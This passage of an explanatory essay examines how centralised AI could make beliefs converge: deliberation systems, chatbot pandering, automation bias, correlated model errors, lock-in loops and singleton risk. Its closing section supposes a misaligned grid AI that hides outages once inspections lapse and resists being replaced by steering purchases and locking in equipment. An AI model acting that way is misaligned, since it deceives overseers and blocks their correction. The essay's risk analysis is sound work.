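3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

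The simulated election can find a compromise that few people would have proposed. Suppose five people discuss who should lose power first in a shortage. Two say factories, two say homes, and one wants to rotate the cuts. If rotation is everyone else's second choice, it beats each alternative by three votes to two. Tessler and colleagues found that this election, rather than the drafting, contributed most to the system's success.

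The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The advantage was modest, but the AI needed only seconds, compared with several minutes for a person. More importantly for shared beliefs, the members' views moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)*. Results were similar in an online assembly of 200 people who reflected the UK's population.

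Participants and outside judges rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative than those written by people. This is some evidence that the system, which aims for approval, did not get it by writing vague statements that everyone could sign. Its treatment of minorities is harder to assess. After the round of criticism, the AI gave minority opinions more weight in its statements than their numbers would justify, yet support for the majority's position rose during the discussions. Some dissenters may therefore have abandoned their objections even though the final text included them. If the minority was right, the discussions would have increased agreement while leaving fewer people with the correct view.

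Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to Science, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that people may trust the system because they think it is objective, even though its results depend on choices such as how it ranks statements. Researchers could test this by showing groups the same statement and telling half of them that a person wrote it. If those groups approved of it less, some of the agreement would have come from the AI label rather than the content.

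Other critics reject the aim of reaching consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never thought a discussion should be steered towards consensus. This criticism has less force when a group has to act. Control room operators have to decide whom to disconnect, whereas five people discussing the voting age can keep disagreeing indefinitely.

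*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. If sceptics don't take part, the participants may agree with one another even though the country as a whole does not.

### How one chatbot can push people apart

Chatbots often adapt to whoever is using them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreeing with users even when agreement isn't warranted. If a chatbot does this with everyone, two people can ask it about the same subject and come away with different impressions of the facts.

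Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) measured this in ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. They had another language model play five kinds of user, from the far left to the far right, in three tones of voice. The simulated users argued about immigration, vaccines and elections without ever stating their ideology, and ended the conversation with a code word once they judged they had won the chatbot over. According to the abstract of the paper, *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

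Two language models in conversation might both change their positions, so Bisbee and colleagues checked whether the simulated users had kept theirs. The simulated users did so in well over two-thirds of conversations for nearly every combination of ideology, tone and topic, and they almost never abandoned their position. The changes in position therefore came mainly from the chatbots.

The chatbots adapted much less when a question had a well-established answer. After each conversation, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election. ChatGPT plainly denied it in about 60–70% of its answers to far-right users and in more than 85% of its answers to centrists and liberals. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no almost every time, whatever the user's politics. Answers about the cause of global warming were also much the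 same for everyone. The news sources the chatbots recommended varied more. ChatGPT also recommended health-food restaurants to far-left users about three times as often as to anyone else.

Real users are usually less consistent than the simulated ones, so Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as a ceiling. They also examined 7,674 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They used pairs of terms such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker" to score the user's wording and ChatGPT's from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). When users' scores rose by 1, ChatGPT's rose by about 0.32. Some of this may be ordinary conversation, since people answering a question about the "death tax" will often repeat the phrase without sharing the politics behind it.

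These results measure the chatbots' answers, not what users went on to believe. Some evidence on users' beliefs comes from Rathje and colleagues (2025), who found that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and leaves them overconfident (cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026). A chatbot can therefore make disagreement harder to resolve even if nobody changes sides, because people who feel surer of their opinions have less reason to listen.

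### Can a chatbot pander and still moderate?

In March 2026, the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He used survey data on policy and social beliefs to test how chatbots steer conversations. Grok steered them towards the centre-right, and ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek towards the centre-left. On average, all four steered hardliners away from extreme views, even when they had information about the user's politics. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable", so it is weaker evidence than the randomised trials.

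The two findings are compatible, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two people stand at 2 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and a chatbot's default answer is 4. Let k measure how far the chatbot adapts to the user. At k = 0 it gives everyone the default answer, at k = 1 it repeats the user's own view, and above 1 its answer is more extreme than the user's view. If people move a share w of the way towards the answer they receive, one conversation multiplies the gap between them by

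1 − w(1 − k).

With w = 0.2, the gap of 4 points changes as follows:

| Adaptation (k) | Answers the two people receive | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 and 5 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 and 6 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 1 and 7 | 4.4 |

At k = 0.5, the chatbot tells each person part of what they want to hear but still brings people's views closer together. Such a chatbot would count as pandering in the audit by Bisbee and colleagues and as moderating in Burn-Murdoch's analysis. The gap grows only if the chatbot's answers are more extreme than its users' own views. Walter told his comparison chatbot to validate people's opinions, and the gap between liberals and conservatives stayed the same, which roughly matches the table's prediction for k = 1.

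### Choices that decide the direction

Walter's first trial is the clearest evidence that harmonisation depends on how people configure a system. Both groups talked to the same model, GPT-4o, and only the hidden instructions differed. The history experiment and the audit also used GPT-4o. The model has therefore shifted opinions slightly to the left, moved people towards the middle and adapted to each user's politics, depending on what people asked it to do.

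The operator of a central AI could remove much of the pandering by making it give everyone the same answer, but any slant in that answer would then reach everyone. If a whole country read summaries like those in the history experiment, the average citizen's views would shift by a tenth of a point, and there would be no comparison group of Wikipedia readers to reveal the shift.

A less drastic remedy is for chatbots to begin with a general answer and adapt it to the user only as the conversation goes on. Cen, who worked on an MIT audit of chatbots' answers about elections, recommended this in an interview with Fortune (2025). It might not work well for long conversations, because Bisbee and colleagues found that the chatbots' answers became slightly more similar to the user's statements with each round.

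*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which summaries shifted readers' attitudes more when they appeared at the top of a page of search results than in the middle. An alarm summary at the top of a control-room screen might similarly influence operators more than the raw readings below it.

Pandering could also affect how a central AI explains its decisions. Suppose it cuts power to two districts because a transformer failed. Many people in one district blame blackouts on wind farms, and many in the other blame underinvestment by private companies. A system that learned to maximise approval might mention low wind to the first district and old equipment to the second. Both explanations could be partly true, but the two districts would agree less about the cause than if they had read the engineers' report.

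### When experts accept wrong advice

The people who supervise a central AI are supposed to notice its mistakes. Experiments show that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good reason to reject it, can weaken their oversight considerably.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with help from what they believed was an AI. Very experienced radiologists graded about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggested grade was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

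Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's does not always stop it from swaying them. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether 12 faces were on the whole more happy or more sad, and then saw the answer of a biased AI. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

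The task was very different from running a power grid, but the figure shows how a safeguard can weaken. Suppose an operator working alone would spot 80 of every 100 mistakes by the AI. If the operator gives up about a third of those correct judgements because the AI disagrees, about 54 remain, and the number of mistakes that get through rises from 20 to about 46.

When a person changes their answer to match an AI's, they may be correcting a mistake or making one. Suppose an operator and an AI disagree 100 times and the AI is right 90 times. An operator who gives way a third of the time, at random, will correct about 30 of their own mistakes and accept about three of the AI's. Their average accuracy improves, but they stop fewer of the AI's errors. To measure automation bias, researchers therefore have to count good and bad changes separately. In infrastructure, the three bad changes may matter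 more than the 30 good ones, since one of them could start a cascade of failures.

Asking operators for their judgement before they see the AI's advice is still useful if somebody records their answers. A supervisor could then see, for example, that four of five control rooms initially disagreed with the AI, even if all five later accepted its advice.

Several independent teams can catch a mistake that one team would miss. If five control rooms get the same wrong advice and each independently has a 54% chance of rejecting it, the chance that all five accept it is about 2%. The true figure would be higher, because a case that confuses one operator will often confuse the others. Having several teams also helps only if a room that rejects the advice can warn the rest, and it doesn't help if the operators have already adopted the AI's approach to every problem.

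### When agreement is worth having

People who work together often need the same facts. A repair crew and a control room must agree on whether a line is live before anyone touches it. During a water shortage, households are more likely to cut back if they all accept that the reservoir is low. A single trusted source of readings could save time and lives, as Chile's telex network may have done during the truck owners' strike. People can accept the same readings without agreeing on what caused the shortage or who should bear the cost.

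Agreement is weaker evidence that a belief is true if people did not form the belief independently. If five engineers all report a crack in a dam after reading the same AI summary, their reports add almost no evidence beyond the summary itself.

False claims can also persuade people, which further weakens the evidence. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 24.4% of people who had read no article on a topic agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read an article by GPT-3, an early language model. Walter's results are more encouraging. People who changed their minds tended to say that they had learned something and trusted the source, and enjoying the conversation did not predict a change. He warns that these are only correlations. His arguments were also fact-checked, but trust would help a false argument just as much.

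Fear can make people appear to agree without changing their beliefs. The volunteers in these experiments risked nothing by disagreeing with a chatbot. People might be more careful about disagreeing with a system that controlled their electricity or their place in a hospital queue, as Chinese officials were with Mao after he purged Peng Dehuai. Anonymous surveys could help distinguish real agreement from feigned agreement. If 90% of staff endorsed the AI's assessment under their own names and 60% did so anonymously, about a third of the apparent supporters would be hiding their doubts.

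Researchers could test whether the AI harmonises operators' beliefs by randomly choosing control rooms to receive its explanation of the coming day, while the others keep their usual briefing. Every operator would privately forecast peak demand before and after the briefing, and the researchers would compare the forecasts with actual demand. If the spread of the forecasts and their average error both fell over several months, the AI would have brought operators' beliefs together by informing them. If only the spread fell, the operators would have lost some of their independence without becoming more accurate.

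## Measurements of similarity among AI systems and in people's writing

A government that wanted to keep some independent judgement could give each control room an AI from a different company. This would prevent shared errors only if the companies' models made different mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving many models the same questions and counting how often they err together. The models err together much more often than independent models would, although the size of the difference depends on how "independent" is defined.

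### How often models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with up to ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

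Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who misread a question also tend to pick the same wrong option without copying. But some pairs of models agreed more often than this could explain. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and neither company has disclosed a link between them.

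Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Buyers tend to want the most accurate models, so they may end up with the ones most likely to make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes also make it harder for one AI to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the other models, wrong answers were marked as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. Weaker models therefore looked more accurate than they were.

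Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. This comparison exaggerates the harm, since 20 good recruiters would also turn down many of the same unsuitable people.

### Newer models

Most of those models are now out of date, but later studies give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

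The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Nine such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones under the formula for averaging correlated errors, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that figure above 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

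All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, so an operator who treated such agreement as near certainty would be seriously mistaken. However, some of these errors may be matters of interpretation, because people often disagreed about the sentences too.

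Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a closer analysis of 15 models, changing supplier lowered the correlation between models only slightly. On a hard set of questions, the average correlation was 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different companies. On an easier, more varied set, the figures were 0.53 and 0.46. At a correlation of 0.38, 15 models are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones.

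Correlations between pairs can still miss the worst case, in which every model fails at once. Suppose three AIs each fail on 20 of 100 cases, and each pair has 10 failures in common. These figures fit two very different situations:

| | The same 10 failures are common to all three | Each pair has a different 10 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which all three fail | 10 | 0 |
| Cases on which at least two fail | 10 | 30 |

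The correlation is the same in both columns. In the right-hand column, at least one AI is always correct, so an operator who could tell which one to trust would always get a correct answer. But a majority vote could fail 30 times, compared with 10 in the left-hand column. Anyone buying several AIs for safety therefore needs to know both how often each pair fails together and how the operators will combine the answers.

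In Chen's data, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. No system that chooses among the models' answers could have got those 17 right. The estimate is rough because it rests on so few problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

### Forecasts of real events

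Forecasting is closer to the work of a control room than answering exam questions is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

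This figure makes the models look more alike than they are, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Suppose two people who have never met know nothing about a set of events and give each one a 50% chance. Both will be 50 points too low when an event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be perfectly correlated. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters from other research, but the comparison holds only if that research measured errors in the same way.

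Spiro also looked for signs that AI errors had spread to people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 179 questions were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. If forecasters had started copying chatbots, their forecasts should have moved towards the models' answers by more than the real outcomes would explain. For every ten points between a forecast and the models' answer, the forecast moved about a quarter of a point towards that answer, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

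This is weak evidence that AI has no influence. The test had only 23% power, so it would have missed a real effect of that size about three times in four. It also used the first forecasts recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the three models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy them. Operators who trust an AI more than their own judgement might behave very differently.

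The models may instead have picked up some of this bias from human writing. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were already too optimistic or pessimistic about much the same subjects as the models. Spiro could compare only five subjects, though, so this finding is tentative.

Newer models also make similar forecasts, with some exceptions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model specially trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers, who work for a forecasting company, then looked for the best combination of five forecasts. Removing Grok 4 from that combination lowered its score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because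 the other could replace it. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, so it improved the combination mainly because its forecasts were different.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) provides the best evidence that using several models can be better than using one. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, forecast questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events. A simple statistical method used past questions to set how much weight each model's forecasts received. On 94 later questions, the weighted combination was more accurate than any single model. The models were still much less accurate than the people betting in the market.

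Kohli tried similar weighting in the sentence test, and it closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one. Using several AIs may therefore be useful for some tasks and nearly redundant for others, and a utility would have to test them on its own work to find out which.

Such a test would also need questions that the models had not seen. In Douven's study, large commercial models seemed to be 36% better than small ones that run on a personal computer, but the difference fell to 9% on questions settled after all the models had finished training. Leaked answers can also distort measures of similarity, because two models that have both read the answer will agree for that reason alone.

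### Choosing models that differ

Counting suppliers is a poor way to choose a varied set of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) introduces a test that needs only samples of the models' writing, which it analyses with a file-compression program. Two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than separately. After adjusting for the texts' length and mix of characters, the test treats the remaining difference as a measure of how differently two models produce their answers.

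They applied this to 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked the same models on ten unrelated tests. Pairs of models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer mistakes on every test, though the link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Differences in the answers' meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the researchers accounted for differences in structure.

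Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers when they voted than other groups of equal ability. This is a useful gain for a test that takes little effort, but most of the wrong answers remain. Tieman and Markou tested only questions with fixed answers, not agents that operate equipment.

### AI traders that read the same news

Shared behaviour can be useful when the models are right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this with AI agents that traded shares. They first gave seven models 64 situations that differed in the share's price, its true value and analysts' opinions. Any competent trader would buy a share priced below its true value, so the researchers subtracted the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how similar the remaining parts were.

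More capable models behaved more alike. Ross and colleagues report that two strong models from different companies were more similar than two weak models from the same company. Averaging the decisions of any number of these models could remove only about half of the remaining variation, about as much as averaging two independent models would.

They conclude that using more suppliers does not deal with the main cause of the similarity. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and in at most four of those pairs did both models come from the same company, so the study could easily have missed an effect of sharing a supplier. The much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues found such an effect. Together, the studies suggest that buying from different companies helps a little, but less than many buyers would expect.

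Ross and colleagues then put copies of one model into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The true value of the share they traded jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. The researchers repeated this with three different models and got the same result.

The benefit disappeared when every AI trader read the same false commentary, which claimed that the share's estimated value was 25–30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The AIs were all selling at the same time, when they should have been buying.

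The result also depended on the model. With the false commentary, Gemini 2.0 Flash traded in the right direction 68% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 42% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment does not show how a mixture would have performed. The market was also very simple, with one share, and each condition was run only three times.

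Ten regional grids that bought AIs from ten companies could still share a weakness if they all relied on one national weather forecast. To avoid this, they would need separate data sources as well as separate models, or at least local readings that could show the forecast was wrong.

### When is agreement suspicious?

Separately built systems can fail together simply because some cases are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for ordinary software. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that researchers have not allowed enough for this. Their criticism has some credibility because they reanalysed data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on.

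They used a method that examiners use to compare pupils. In it, the chance that model j gets question i right rises with

aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ,

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, and aᵢ is how much ability matters for that question. If the models still agree more than this predicts, the extra agreement is a sign of monoculture.

In the data on roughly 70 models, most of the extra agreement disappeared once the calculation accounted for question difficulty. Some pairs looked slightly less alike than independent models would. In the larger set, which included many models that anyone can download, some extra agreement remained. Those models also fell into two groups that seemed to reflect who had built them.

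No baseline is obviously the right one. Jo and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, however strong. With a very simple baseline, researchers will find monoculture almost everywhere. They therefore have to decide in advance which causes of agreement to regard as normal.

The measured similarity also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models did not appear to be correlated, because a question they all missed was counted as hard. The similarity among them showed up once the researchers added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right. This kind of test could therefore miss the similarity in a market where every model was alike. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened in the smaller dataset, so they left open whether those models are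 a monoculture.

When AIs fail together, the best remedy depends on the cause. A different model may help if the AIs share a flaw from similar training, but spare capacity will do more good than another AI if the case is hard for every method.

Whether a question is hard for people or only for AI also matters. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained only 7–14% of the shortfall in the main test. Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models' own answers. A question that people find easy but every AI gets wrong would therefore count as a shared error in Kohli's study and as a hard question in Jo and colleagues' study. A utility considering replacing its engineers with AI should worry most about such questions, because the engineers would have got them right.

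### The range of facts in AI answers

Models can also be alike in what they leave out. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims each of 27 models made about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. They asked each model about every topic in 200 ways, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped those that meant the same thing.

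The score is the exponential of the entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread over different claims. If four claims are equally common, the score is 4. If one claim makes up 85% of the total and three others make up 5% each, the score is only about 1.8, because most answers make the same claim.

GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621. The top web pages from a Google search scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher, and the true gap is probably larger because of how the researchers matched the samples. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reversed the comparison and described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but on the paper's figures it is about 16% less varied.

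Newer models made a wider range of claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Letting a model look up web pages before answering also widened the range considerably. But larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones.

These results do not show that people who use chatbots learn fewer facts. The search score came from up to 40 web pages on each topic, and few people read that many. Someone who reads only the first page might see less variety than someone who asks a chatbot several questions. Wright and colleagues also did not check whether the claims were true, so some of the web's extra variety may be mistakes.

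The study's results on local knowledge are more troubling. For topics about particular countries, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly better for five of the eight countries, and did not match the local version significantly better for any. The researchers asked their questions in English, which may partly explain this. But a central AI with the same tendency could draw on foreigners' descriptions of a country's railways and miss what the country's own engineers have written about them. An obvious remedy would be to let it search the engineers' documents.

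### Similar style without the same opinions

People's writing may also be converging. An analysis of more than 880,000 texts, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, found that writing had become more similar in style, with no change in overall meaning. Similar prose therefore isn't reliable evidence of similar beliefs. For example, two engineers can use the same AI to tidy up their reports and still disagree about whether a dam is safe.

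A common style could still make a supervisor's job harder. If five reports sound alike, the supervisor may not be able to tell whether five people independently reached the same conclusion or one AI wrote them all. An AI that polishes the reports could also remove hesitant phrases that might have warned the supervisor that an engineer was unsure.

### When models learn from the people they advise

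AI companies train new models partly on what people write and prefer. If an earlier model influenced those people, the new one may learn the earlier model's opinions as if they were independent human judgement. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) explores whether this could entrench a false belief.

Suppose an engineer thinks a pump will last another year and tells an AI. The AI includes her opinion in its advice, and she takes the advice as confirmation. She becomes more confident, although nobody has inspected the pump. If the AI then learns from her increased confidence, it counts the same opinion again.

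In the formal version, n people repeatedly measure some unknown quantity, such as the strength of a dam. Each measurement contains a random error. The people tell one AI what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports back. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it. The group is certain to settle on a false value if

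nλ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. With 10,000 people, weights above 0.01 are enough. Real evidence accumulates one measurement at a time, but above the threshold the double-counted confidence multiplies in every round and soon outweighs any new measurement. The group then becomes certain of an answer that still contains its early errors. Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the truth.

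The result depends on nobody noticing the double counting. It also assumes fixed weights, although Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that each person's influence usually shrinks as a group grows. An AI that learned about the dam from sensors and ignored its users' opinions would have a λ₁ of zero, which would break the loop. Ignoring opinions is easier when measuring water levels than when judging whether the public will accept a planned power cut, because there people's opinions are the evidence.

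Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy played a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert, who summarised everyone's opinions and reported back. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. In a debate about the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

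The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, and nobody received new evidence. All the simulated people were copies of one model, so the result may reflect GPT-4.1 Nano more than human groups. Qiu and colleagues note that the simulated people adopted more cautious opinions more often with some models than with others. The three models in the simulated share market also responded differently to the same false commentary. A simulation with one model is therefore a poor guide to how a population of people, or even of other AIs, would behave.

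Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. By their main measure, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

They also checked what happened when a new version of a model replaced an old one. If the loop exists, a version trained on more recent human data should speed up the loss of variety. The trend in the main measure turned downwards at all three updates they could study. But when they followed the most active users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. They describe the findings as early-stage evidence.

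Even a clear fall in variety would not prove that users' beliefs had converged. People who ask about fewer political subjects may disagree about them as much as ever, and variety may have fallen because users found new uses for each version. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their users, which could distinguish between these explanations. For example, a company could keep some volunteers on a model that never learned from users' opinions, give others the usual updates, and ask both groups the same questions every few months.

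## Analyses of catastrophic risk from a single system

Researchers can't run trials on the collapse of a country, so evidence about the worst outcomes consists of reasoned scenarios and expert judgement. A good scenario sets out each step towards a disaster and the safeguard that would have to fail there, so engineers can look for weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. It can't show how often the disaster would happen. Sienicki and Sienicki analyse how AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation, but give no probability for it.

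A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before. The whole scenario has a less than 2% chance of happening, even though every step is plausible. If each step has an 80% chance, the figure is 26%. Experts who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the outcome.

### The case for a single authority

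The main argument for putting one decision-maker in charge, given by Bostrom (2005) in *What is a Singleton?*, is that it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve. Bostrom calls this decision-maker a singleton. It could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and would control major matters such as taxation and territory. It might be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine.

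Suppose two rival countries are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. The table shows how much one of them gains or loses, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival does not build it | The rival builds it |
|---|---|---|
| This country does not build it | 0 | −50 |
| This country builds it | +10 | −20 |

Each country does better by building the weapon whatever its rival does, so both build it and lose 20, although they would have lost nothing if neither had built it. A treaty can solve this if each country can check that the other is complying. A singleton could solve it without trust, because it could inspect both countries and stop either from building the weapon. Bostrom also mentions a wasteful race to colonise space, and the danger that one state or small group will gain a decisive technological lead and use it against everyone else.

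A central AI for one country's infrastructure would not be a singleton, since it would have no power over other countries and its own government could replace it. It might stop regions from hoarding vaccines, but it could not end an arms race between countries. People would have to accept an authority that nobody could challenge to get the largest benefits in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom acknowledges that trying to create a singleton by force could do great harm.

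A singleton might form without a central machine. If all advanced societies came to accept the same values and goals, Bostrom would count them as one agency. Agreement about facts alone would not be enough, but an AI that also led people to share the same values could remove some of the same checks that a world government would.

### How a mistake could become permanent

The main danger Bostrom sees is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, because "all the eggs are in one basket". In a world of many states, a country with a disastrous economic system may fall behind its competitors, but its people can emigrate, it can adopt technology developed elsewhere, and more successful societies can inspire reform. None of this could happen under a bad singleton.

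Surveillance and other security technologies might let a singleton suppress opposition forever. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes another way power could become permanent. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, and stayed that way, whoever held the territory at the start could keep it indefinitely. The argument is about settled star systems, so it is very speculative and has little bearing on a grid operator whose power stations depend on foreign parts and fuel.

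Making an AI's goals permanent would be harmful even if they seemed sensible at first. An AI designed in 1950 to supply the cheapest electricity would have burned coal without counting the harm from its smoke. Later generations could correct this if they were able to change the goal, but a singleton that kept its first goals would prevent them from acting on what they had learned.

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could deliberately maintain different societies and let its inhabitants choose its goals, so he doesn't conclude that the world should avoid one. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because people have moved from small bands to nation states and international organisations. That trend is weak evidence, since the United Nations had 51 members when it began and now has 193.

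### An honest error in the objective

A disaster could begin with officials asking for the wrong thing. Suppose ten regions each keep ten spare transformers. Officials tell a central AI to minimise costs. No storm in its records has destroyed more than 15 transformers, so it keeps 20 in a shared store and sells the other 80. Each year without a severe storm makes this decision look better. The government then puts fuel reserves and medicine stocks under the same system, which reduces them for the same reason.

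Then a storm destroys 60 transformers in five regions. Forty substations have no replacement, and a large transformer can take more than a year to build. Hospitals in those regions run out of backup fuel and medicine while the power is still off.

The AI followed its instructions throughout. Centralisation had removed the check that comes from comparing people who do the same job differently. Independent operators would also have made mistakes, but some would probably have kept larger stocks out of caution or habit and could have lent spares to the rest. A smaller shortage in one region might also have warned the others in time.

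Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining any. In the example, the government would lose control if nobody could tell which instruction had caused the shortage, or if nobody had the authority to change it. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. If parliament can still vote to rebuild the stocks, it can prevent another terrible winter after this one.

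### A misaligned system

A misaligned AI pursues something its designers did not intend. Suppose developers train a central AI by rewarding it for keeping reported outages low. It can do this by preventing outages or by recording them as planned maintenance. Inspectors check the records closely during testing, so the AI prevents outages. After it goes into service, inspections become rare and the AI starts recording outages as planned maintenance.

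The same training could lead it to resist replacement, because a new system might report the outages. It might advise against buying a rival product, or arrange the equipment so that no other system can run it. It would not need to be hostile or conscious to do this, because more resources and continued operation help with many different goals. Sienicki and Sienicki stress, however, that a capable AI will not necessarily seek them.

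A separate electricity company has its own meters, and a separate hospital has its own record of when its lights went out. If one AI collected and summarised all these records, people would lose these independent observations and have to judge the AI's performance from its own account.

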